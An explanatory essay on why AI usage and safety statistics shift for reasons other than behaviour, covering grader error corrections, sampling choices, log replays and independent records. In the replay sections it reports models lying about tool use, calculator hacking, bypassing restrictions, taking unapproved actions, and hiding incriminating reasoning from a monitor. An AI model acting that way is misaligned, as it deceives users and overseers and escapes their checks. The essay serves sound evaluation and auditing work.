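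The unit of record also affects measures of quality. A Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, while an API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a session, because nothing in the data links a request to earlier ones. In November, the grader judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful but only 49% of API records. Appel and colleagues suggest that people in a conversation can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. But if Claude's first attempt at a program fails and its second works, the exchange counts as one success when recorded as a conversation and as a failure and a success when recorded as two API records. Part of the gap could therefore remain even if Claude served both groups equally well.

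### Use that moves out of the log

Anthropic also estimates the value of the tasks people bring to Claude, using the average US wage for the occupations that perform them. On Claude.ai, the estimate fell from $49.30 an hour in the first edition to $47.90 in February 2026, while it rose for the API. Both changes can occur without anyone changing what they do. If a programming task worth $60 an hour moves from Claude.ai to the API, the Claude.ai average falls and the API average rises. Anthropic says the fall on Claude.ai was partly due to coding work moving to the API and partly to an increase in simple questions about subjects such as sports results and the weather.

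The Index's API figures cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so they exclude requests that many companies make to Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud Vertex. If a large customer service company stopped buying directly from Anthropic, its conversations would disappear from the Index and customer service use would appear to decline.

The misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues published for OpenAI exclude some kinds of use, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The rates can change when people move into or out of these excluded uses. If programmers leave ChatGPT for Codex, false claims about finished code may become rarer in the published rates even if the models have not become more honest.

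The range of conversations the audit covers may also change, for example if OpenAI's software becomes able to process attachments. Suppose the misbehaviour rate is 100 per 100,000 turns in conversations without attachments and 400 in conversations with them, and that a tenth of all turns are in conversations with attachments. Once the software can process attachments, the published rate will rise from 100 to 130. A newspaper could report this as a 30% increase in misbehaviour, although only the audit's coverage would have changed.

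### Which week the sample covers

Until June 2026, each edition of the Index described about a week of use. The February sample ran from the 5th to the 12th, when students in some countries were on holiday. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February. Anthropic found that it fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on a break and by 5 points where classes were in session. If coursework would have fallen by 5 points everywhere without the holidays, the holidays explain only about 2 of the 7 points.

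That leaves a 5-point fall in coursework to explain. The sample also overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which attracted many first-time users, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. But new users with purely personal questions cannot account for the fall. Enough of them to dilute coursework from 19% to 14% would also have diluted work from 46% to about 34%, and work still made up roughly 46% of conversations in February. Either students were using Claude less for coursework even in term time, or the new users also had many conversations about work.

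Anthropic introduced continuous sampling in June 2026, and it shows that the measured share of personal use depends on which days are sampled. Personal use makes up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If traffic were equal every day, a sample from Friday to Monday would put personal use at about 42%, while one from Monday to Friday would put it at 35%. That difference is as large as the rise between November and February, but it does not explain the rise, because the November and February samples both ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday.

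Some events affect usage for only a few days. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on the 16th. Claude's usefulness to taxpayers would look very different in a one-week sample ending on the 15th than in one starting on the 16th.

The new method improves later comparisons but interrupts the old series. The June figures imply that personal use was about 39% over a full week, compared with 42% in February, but the difference may arise because the June edition reports chat and Cowork together, and people may use Cowork more for their jobs. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic still listed the Index's last update as 26 June, so there was not yet a second edition based on continuous sampling to compare with the first.

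The choice of weeks also affects the rates that Williams and colleagues measured. In the median category, these rates varied more within one model's deployment than between models. Besides OpenAI's changes to the standing instructions, chance probably contributes to this variation, at least in the rarer categories. The GPT-5 sample contains about 200,000 conversations from three months, or roughly 15,000 a week, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear in one or two conversations in a typical week. OpenAI adds half a case to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so a week with no cases gets a rate of 3.3 per 100,000 and a week with two cases gets 16.7. Fivefold differences like this are routine in such small samples, even when the behaviour has not become more common.

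Williams and colleagues suggest that forecasts might improve if they used only the most recent conversations, which should be more like upcoming traffic. But a shorter period also contains fewer cases, and holidays and other temporary events affect it more.

### Rare events and false alarms

A small change in the grader matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a problem occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and the grader flags all of these but also 0.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 100 real cases and about 500 false ones, which gives a score of about 0.6%.

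Most of that score now comes from the false-alarm term in the identity for M. If the problem became twice as common, the score would rise only from 0.6% to 0.7%. If a new grader wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless conversations instead of 0.5%, the score would fall to 0.5%. The provider would see the same fall if it kept the old grader and the problem disappeared completely.

The detector that Williams and colleagues used to recognise tests caught nearly all of them, but it also mislabelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Suppose someone ran it on 300,000 conversations to find researchers secretly testing ChatGPT, and one conversation in 1,000 was such a test. It would flag nearly all 300 tests, along with about 16,000 conversations from ordinary users, or more than 50 for each real test.

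The same arithmetic applies to estimates of mental health crises. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI called the figures initial estimates and warned that, because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly.

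OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, false alarms alone would produce that figure. Its false-alarm rate cannot have been higher than that, but even at half that rate, half of the flagged messages would be false alarms.

The share of users is even more fragile, because each message gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a single flag is enough to count the user. False alarms would make up only a tenth of the flagged messages. But among people who send 50 messages a week, about 0.05% would receive a false flag, which is most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported. If these people sent 100 messages a week instead, the share with a false flag would double to 0.1%, and ChatGPT's users would seem less healthy because they were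 sending more messages.

This example probably overstates the problem, since the same people, such as a novelist writing about psychosis, tend to trigger false alarms repeatedly. The true numbers could also be higher than OpenAI's, because a grader will miss people who hide their distress or express it in an unfamiliar way. The estimates are good evidence that a service of this size needs to handle such conversations well, but much weaker evidence about trends unless OpenAI keeps the grader and the counting rule the same.

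### Counts that rise when somebody looks harder

Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in behaviour in official statistics. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material found on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. NCMEC received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, which looks like a huge increase in the use of AI to create abusive images.

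Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material while scanning data it had collected to train AI models. The images counted as "AI-related" because Amazon found them in that data, whether or not AI had made them. Amazon also said that it would rather report too much than miss a case. If Amazon filed 90% of a million reports, the other 100,000 would still be a serious increase, about 50% over the 2024 total, but far smaller than the 15-fold rise in the full count.

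Amazon was right to scan its training data, and a company that did not scan would have had nothing to report. If readers treat the count of reports as a ranking of offenders, a company therefore looks worse for having checked. The count is also a poor guide for investigators because, according to NCMEC, Amazon's reports lacked the details about the material's origin that police would need to act on them.

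The number of reports OpenAI sent to NCMEC rose about 79-fold, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025. The pieces of content in those reports rose about 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. The two increases differ because of the unit of record, since the earlier reports contained more than three items each on average and the later ones about one. OpenAI attributed the growth partly to greater capacity for reviewing material, and partly to more users and more products that accept images.

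California will soon publish a similar statistic about suicide. Its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of these referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year.

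A rise in referrals could come from more distress or better detection. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations with people in crisis in one year, detects 40% of them, and makes 4,000 referrals. The next year there are 8,000 such conversations, but a better detector finds 70% of them and makes 5,600 referrals. Referrals rise by 40% even though crisis conversations fall by 20%. False alarms could also outnumber the correct referrals in either year. If the service handles 100 million conversations a year and wrongly makes a referral in one out of 10,000, it adds about 10,000 referrals for people who were not in crisis.

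Operators have good reason to accept many false alarms, because an unnecessary referral usually does little harm and a missed crisis can be fatal. But publishing the count may discourage them from doing so, because an operator that detects fewer crises will report a lower number and may look safer. The law requires operators to describe their procedures for detecting suicidal thoughts, which should help readers notice a major change of method. It does not require them to report how many conversations they handled or how many referrals a reviewer judged correct. With those two numbers, the Office of Suicide Prevention could at least tell whether a higher count came from more users or from more false alarms.

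## Separating the causes by rescoring and replaying logs

An analyst who has the stored conversations, not just the published scores, can often change one factor at a time to find out why a score moved. The usual order is the grader, then the mix of users and tasks, then the model.

### Scoring the same conversations with both graders

A provider that replaces its grader should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while. Suppose the new grader from the earlier worked example, which raises fewer false alarms, takes over between March and April, and the true misbehaviour rate falls from 1.0% to 0.8% at the same time.

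| | March log | April log |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 1.30% | 1.14% |
| New grader | 0.90% | 0.74% |

The published score comes from the old grader in March and the new one in April, so it falls by 0.56 percentage points. The change of grader accounts for 0.40 points of this, which is the difference between the rows. The other 0.16 points, the difference between the columns, come from something else, in this case the model. If the two rows gave different falls, the graders would probably disagree more about some kinds of conversation than others, and the analyst should report both falls.

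Anthropic filled in one extra cell of such a table when it had Sonnet 3.7 relabel its August 2025 conversations, which halved the apparent rise in automation. Williams and colleagues likewise used recalculated GPT-5 results from one set of safety tests, because OpenAI had changed its graders since first publishing them. Such rescoring is not routine, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and data sets change.

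Comparing average scores can miss changes in how a model scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was somewhat more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma model was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could convert the old scores into the new ones. The new Mistral model gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although it wrote a different justification for each.

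These failures need different remedies. An analyst can correct a uniform shift by recalibrating, but has to rescore the old material if the ranking has changed. A grader that no longer distinguishes good from bad should not be used. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 trial calls on a fixed set of items to find out which problem exists. In their test on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the trial correctly showed that the new grader was stricter. It estimated the shift at 0.45 standard deviations, but a larger set gave 0.73, so a small trial is better at detecting a change than at measuring it.

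Their graders gave numerical scores to proposals. For yes-or-no labels on conversations, the analyst can instead count how many conversations each grader flags that the other does not. Two graders could each flag 1% of a log without flagging any of the same conversations.

The provider needs to do this rescoring before it loses the old grader. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an essay-marking study, lost access to one of its models during the study when the model's provider restricted it. A model's labels can also change while its name stays the same. *QuantiBias* (2026) had a Gemini model label the same answers again a day later, with nothing changed on the researchers' side, and the model moved 24 of 75 answers out of the category it had originally chosen. The study then fixed the software to one version for all later scoring.

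Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, offers a way to catch silent changes in a grader. A company regularly has its grader rescore a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Because the items and labels stay the same, only a change in the grader can systematically alter how well its scores agree with the labels. Li combines the results in a running product, like the one in the audit of token counts, so the company can check after every item without accumulating false alarms. An ordinary significance test repeated at every step raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li's method detected an unannounced switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs.

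If the product's score and the grader's agreement with people shift at about the same time, Li's rule is to attribute the change in score to the grader. This is a sensible precaution, but the company could take longer to discover that the product has also got worse. A fixed set has no examples of new uses, so the company should add to it from time to time.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

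Running two graders side by side reveals how much they differ, but not which is closer to the truth. If people have labelled enough conversations to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the analyst can work backwards from the score. With one group, the formula for the score is

**M = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp)**

Solving for the true rate gives

**p = (M + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)**

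Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as graders. In the original worked example, the score was 1.295%, with Se = 0.8 and Sp = 0.995. The correction gives 0.00795 / 0.795 = 1%, the true rate.

The result depends heavily on Sp. In the table, the score stays at 1.295% and Se stays at 0.8, while only the analyst's estimate of Sp changes.

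| Estimated Sp | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.50% |
| 0.996 | 1.12% |
| 0.995 (correct) | 1.00% |
| 0.994 | 0.88% |
| 0.990 | 0.37% |
| 0.985 | −0.26% |

A mistake in Se changes the estimate much less. If the true rate is 1%, an analyst who took Se to be 0.7 when it was 0.8 would get 1.14%. At that rate there are 99 good turns for every bad one, so a small error in Sp shifts the estimate about 99 times as much as an equal error in Se.

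Estimating Sp precisely takes a lot of human work. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless turns and find that the grader wrongly flagged five. The best estimate of Sp is 0.995, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.988 to 0.998. The corrected rate could then range from about 0.2% to 1.4%, even if the analyst knew Se exactly. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates were negative on a set of film data where the estimate of specificity relied on only three labels.

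Low sensitivity causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines AI agents that handle transactions, and its grader found only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present. If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.2 and never raises a false alarm, a score of 10% means a true rate of 50%. A score of zero is weak evidence that faults are absent. If a sample contained ten faulty conversations, such a grader would miss all of them about 11% of the time, and more often if its misses tend to occur together.

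*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is close to zero. If a grader flags 30% of bad turns and 20% of good ones, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the score becomes ten points in the corrected rate.

Even good estimates of Se and Sp may not apply to new material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's accuracy on comparisons involving AI-written reviews of scientific papers, then used the same figures to correct comparisons between human reviewers. The paper calls the assumption that the figures carry over plausible but untested. An AI provider would make the same assumption if it measured its grader on English conversations with one model and applied the correction to Turkish conversations with the next model.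 It is safer to have people label some conversations from each important group, and to repeat this for each new model.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating Se and Sp. The grader labels the whole log, and people also label a random sample of it. A later version, called PPI++, calculates the rate as

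**estimate = H + λ × (M − m)**

H is the rate that people find in the sample, m is the grader's rate in the same sample, and M is the grader's rate in the whole log. If m is above M, the sample probably contains slightly too many bad turns, so the formula lowers H by an amount that depends on the weight λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, setting it to 1 gives the original method, and PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

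Suppose the grader flags 1.30% of 100,000 turns. People label a random sample of 5,000 of the 100,000 turns and find 48 bad ones (0.96%). The grader flags 66 of the same 5,000 (1.32%). For the grader in the worked example, the best λ is about 0.6, so the estimate is 0.96 + 0.6 × (1.30 − 1.32), or about 0.95%. Its standard error is about 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for the human labels alone. To get the same precision without the grader, people would have to label about twice as many turns.

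A poor grader makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, if the sample is random and the human labels are right. The provider should also hide the grader's verdict from the people who label the sample. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the verdict, which may have nudged people towards agreeing with it.

Both methods are useful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that an analyst can reuse the same Se and Sp estimates for several models if the grader is equally accurate on all of them, whereas PPI++ needs human labels for each model's own replies. Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that earlier results do not influence which items people label, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites newer versions that allow such influence.

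For very rare behaviour, a plain random sample is too small to help. If a model misbehaves in 10 out of 100,000 turns, a sample of 5,000 has about a 60% chance of containing no cases. The provider would need to sample suspicious turns more heavily and weight the results, as Pinterest does.

### Separating a change in the mix from a change within groups

Once the grader's errors are under control, the analyst can ask whether the conversations have changed. A method named after the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955, divides a change in an average into two parts:

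**composition part = sum over g of (w′_g − w_g) × (p_g + p′_g) / 2**

**within-group part = sum over g of (p′_g − p_g) × (w_g + w′_g) / 2**

As before, w_g is a group's share of the log and p_g is its rate. Dashes mark the later period. Each part uses the average of the two periods, so the two parts add up to the total change and the result does not depend on which period the analyst starts from.

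In the earlier example of lost conversations, the first group had a rate of 2.2% and shrank from 40% of the log to 15%, while the second had a rate of 0.2% and grew from 60% to 85%. The composition part is −0.25 × 2.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.5 percentage points. Neither group's rate changed, so the within-group part is zero and the whole fall from 1.0% to 0.5% is due to composition.

Suppose the model also improves, so that the first group's rate drops from 2.2% to 1.8%. The average in the log falls by 0.56 points to 0.44%. The composition part is −0.25 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.45, and the within-group part is −0.4 × 0.275 = −0.11, so only about a fifth of the published improvement comes from the model.

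The accuracy of the result depends on how the analyst divides the log into groups. If the analyst divided it by country and the missing customers were spread evenly across countries, the rate would seem to fall within every country, and the method would attribute the whole change to better behaviour. The method also cannot show why a group shrank, because the numbers are the same whether customers leave, move to another product or have conversations that the provider stops storing.

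In June 2026, Anthropic similarly divided the 0.37-point autonomy gap between Claude Code and its chat products. Two thirds of the gap, or roughly 0.25 points, came from people delegating more for the same kind of output. The other third, about 0.12 points, came from people using the products for different kinds of output. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 types of output shown.

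Conversations that produce the same kind of output may still involve different tasks. People may choose Claude Code for scripts they are happy to hand over and chat for those they want to discuss. If so, part of the larger share reflects that choice. Anthropic did check one other explanation, that Claude Code sessions use its most capable models much more often. Among conversations with Sonnet models only, the gap was still 0.26 points, and Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model.

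### Replaying old conversations with a new model

To learn how a different model would have answered the same people, an analyst needs to replay the logs rather than rescore them. In a replay, the new model answers the opening part of an old conversation. In OpenAI's version, called deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues grade these replies, use the rate of misbehaviour as a forecast, and then apply the same graders to real conversations after release.

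The study used the sample of about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments described earlier. The researchers used conversations with each model to make forecasts for the next one, covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in 20 categories. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They later improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, though not entirely before release.

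They compared the replays with two simpler methods. The first was to use OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real user requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The second was to assume that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

Replays were better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts for seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts involved extremism, where no model failed the test, so it could not predict any change. Without those three cases, the lead shrinks to nine correct predictions against seven, out of ten. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the replays were right 20 times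 and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. According to OpenAI, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might lead to a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much further off. The table gives a few of the GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
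| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. They also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it more than tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

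Overall, the replays predicted no better than assuming nothing would change. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66) on a measure that penalises forecasts more the lower the probability they gave to the observed counts. The average depends on a few common behaviours. Leaving out fabricated facts would put the replays ahead, while leaving out lying about tools would put them much further behind.

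Williams and colleagues point out that the replays were more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a company most needs to know about. However, this comparison favours the replays, because a no-change forecast is by definition badly wrong in those categories. In the nine categories with smaller changes, the replays were more accurate in only three, and a company cannot know in advance which categories will have large changes.

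The evidence against using Challenging Prompts to forecast rates is also moderate. Replays were closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers found and corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not count as confirmation.

Replays can also expose new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have discovered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

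### Finding the source of a forecasting error

A wrong forecast could mean that users asked GPT-5.4 different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or that the replay software did not behave like the real ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on the conversations users had with it after release.

| Comparison | What differs | Error it measures |
|---|---|---|
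| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, and its real replies | The software | Pipeline mismatch |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and replayed on its own | The conversations | Change in prompts |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and its real replies | Both | Total error |

The errors multiply:

**forecast / observed = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / observed)**

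An accurate total doesn't prove that the replay works well, because errors can cancel. For example, if the change in prompts halves the forecast and the pipeline doubles it, the forecast still comes out right.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the pipeline. With a perfect pipeline, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. Changed prompts can therefore explain at most that much of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the pipeline. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, and they have since fixed this.

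An analyst can use the same comparisons to explain a past change in the score. Replaying the old conversations through both models estimates the effect of changing the model, and replaying both sets of conversations through the new model estimates the effect of the change in prompts. Each comparison uses the same pipeline, so faults that affect both sides equally cancel out.

### Replaying agents that use tools

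Replays are hardest when a model acts on the outside world. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used may have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the replay is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. At first, a judging model asked which of two sessions was real picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if the judging model could not tell the sessions apart.

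OpenAI has continued to use the method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in simulated deployment, GPT-5.6 Sol bypassed restrictions, took unapproved actions and lied to users far more than GPT-5.5. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Sol and Astra. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's replays and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%.

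Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of that size, but the monitor might explain some of it. It judged misbehaviour from the models' private reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor was only about 47% as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. Astra also remarked more often that it might be in a test, but the fall was about the same, at 57%, when OpenAI excluded those tasks. A real improvement still seems likely, because Astra also did better in tests based on its actions. In one test, it tried to get around a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

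### WildChat as an outside check

Regulators and academics usually can't access a provider's logs, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024, from users who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats to forecast the misbehaviour rates of three GPT-5 models. Their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed OpenAI's own recent conversations. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, when guessing would get about 50%.

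Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Conversations from WildChat also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though they were originally held with much older models. This accuracy is enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not to verify a provider's claim to have reduced a problem by 20%.

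Old chats are least useful for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. Errors in the six categories most closely tied to such work were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Outsiders also cannot see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, so most of the information remained.

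Researchers can use WildChat to compare models from competing companies on the same questions. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models in almost the same order as Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. They caution that both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, instead of the rarer dangers that Petri is meant to find. Because WildChat is public, a provider could also game the comparison by training its models on those conversations.

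### Users who adapt, shared errors and missing records

A replay keeps the user's side of the conversation fixed, so it cannot show how people adapt to a new model. If a model gets better at reading contracts, more people will bring it contracts, and the old log will contain too few of them. It also cannot show whether employees have begun to pad their use because of a ranking. OpenAI's replays generate only the next reply, but preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Simulated users might continue a conversation plausibly, but they would not reproduce what real people learn over weeks of use.

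Accurate forecasts also do not prove that the graders are accurate. Williams and colleagues used the same graders for the forecasts and the outcomes, so any type of lie that the graders always miss is absent from both. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could match an observed rate of 10 when the true rate is 50. Only independent labels, such as those from human reviewers, can reveal this error. Many of the graders depend on the models' reasoning, so the problem may grow if future models' reasoning shows less of their intentions.

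Replays can also miss rare events. OpenAI says its replays cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million.

A replay can only use stored conversations, so the forecasts and later measurements in OpenAI's ChatGPT study share the same gaps in coverage. If a provider moved its riskiest customers to an unlogged product, replays of the remaining conversations would predict a low rate of misbehaviour, and later measurements from the log would match that prediction.

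## Separating the causes with independent records and staggered announcements

An analyst needs evidence from outside a usage log to find out what it leaves out, or whether employees padded it to climb a ranking. Health researchers and criminologists have dealt with similar problems for decades, and some of their methods would also work for AI usage logs.

### A second record of the same patients

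Judging by insurance claims, sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed to be becoming much more common in US hospitals. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, compared the diagnosis codes on these claims with clinical records from about 7.8 million hospital stays between 2009 and 2014. In the clinical records, they counted a patient as having sepsis if doctors had taken a blood culture and given antibiotics, usually for at least four days, and the patient showed signs of organ failure, such as needing a ventilator. They used the same criteria for every year, regardless of which code the hospital had chosen.

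Sepsis rose 10.3% a year when measured by the codes, but 0.6% a year when measured by the clinical criteria. The second rate is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Over five years, those rates amount to increases of about 63% and 3%.

Part of the difference came from more thorough coding. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with a sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. Combined with the 3% increase in cases, this would raise the number of coded patients by only about 26%, so hospitals probably also gave the code to more patients who did not meet the criteria. Rhee and colleagues think doctors had become better at recognising sepsis, including milder cases.

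Adding milder cases also makes treatment look more successful. The death rate fell by 7.0% a year among patients with a sepsis code, but by 3.3% among those who met the clinical criteria. Even the smaller fall is misleading, because hospitals were sending more sepsis patients to hospices, where deaths did not count as hospital deaths. The combined rate of death or discharge to a hospice did not change significantly. A customer-service chatbot could appear to improve in the same way by passing difficult customers to human staff, so an auditor should count failed conversations and handovers together.

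Trends in clinical records can be artefacts too. Doctors were ordering more tests for lactate, a substance in the blood that can indicate organ trouble, so Rhee and colleagues decided in advance to leave it out of their trend. When they included it, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year. Codes can also miss a rise. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that between 2009 and 2018 sepsis rose by 2.8% a year according to clinical records but fell by 4.0% a year according to explicit sepsis codes.

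If an audit score measures how often an AI model falsely reports testing its code, the second record could be the test runs and results stored in the customer's build system. An auditor could match the model's statements to this record. If the grader reported fewer false statements but the share contradicted by the record stayed the same, the improvement would probably be an artefact. The comparison works best if the people who keep the second record have no stake in the score.

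### Estimating the cases that everybody missed

Two records can agree even when both are incomplete. To check for this, doctors working with Rhee and colleagues read 510 randomly selected patient files without knowing how the codes or the clinical criteria had classified them. They estimated that the codes identified 32.3% of sepsis cases and the criteria 69.7%. A similar comparison, *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients by reading their files, but in only 1.0% by counting explicit codes.

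Reading random files is practical for a condition that affects several patients in every hundred. For misbehaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 turns, an auditor can instead have two reviewers search the same conversations independently. If they find n₁ and n₂ cases, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

Suppose a human reviewer finds 60 cases and a grader finds 50, including 30 that the human also found. The human found 60% of the grader's cases, so the auditor assumes that the human found 60% of all cases, which makes the total 100. The human and the grader found 80 different cases between them, so they probably missed about 20.

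The estimate is too low if the same cases are easy for both reviewers. Suppose there are 100 cases, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. Each reviewer finds all the obvious ones and a random fifth of the subtle ones. Each then finds 60, with about 52 in common, so the formula gives a total of 69. Together the reviewers have found 68 different cases, so they appear to have missed one when they have missed 32. Two graders built on the same model are especially likely to have this problem.

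An auditor can also add conversations with known misbehaviour to the live traffic and count how many the provider finds. This tests the whole process, including the filters that decide which conversations reach the grader. Suppose the auditor adds 200 such conversations each month, and the provider finds 160 in March and 120 in April. Over the same period, the provider's published misbehaviour rate for real conversations falls from 0.8% to 0.6%. If there are no false alarms, dividing by the detection rates of 80% and 60% gives a true rate of 1.0% in both months.

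Planted conversations have to resemble real misbehaviour, including its subtle forms, or the detection rate will be too high. The provider's staff and models should be unable to recognise them as planted. The auditor has to keep a private list of these conversations and remove them from the data before anyone calculates the published score.

### Asking the people affected

Some events never enter any official record. The Crime Survey for England and Wales therefore asks a sample of residents about crimes they have experienced. The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) explains that the survey also asks victims whether they told the police. Statisticians can then estimate how many crimes the police heard about and compare this with the number they recorded:

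**recorded crimes = crimes × share reported × share of reports recorded**

Suppose the survey indicates that there were a million crimes and that victims reported 400,000 of them to the police, who recorded 300,000, or 75% of those reported. If the police record 340,000 the next year and the survey results stay the same, recorded crime has risen by 13% only because the police now record 85% of reports.

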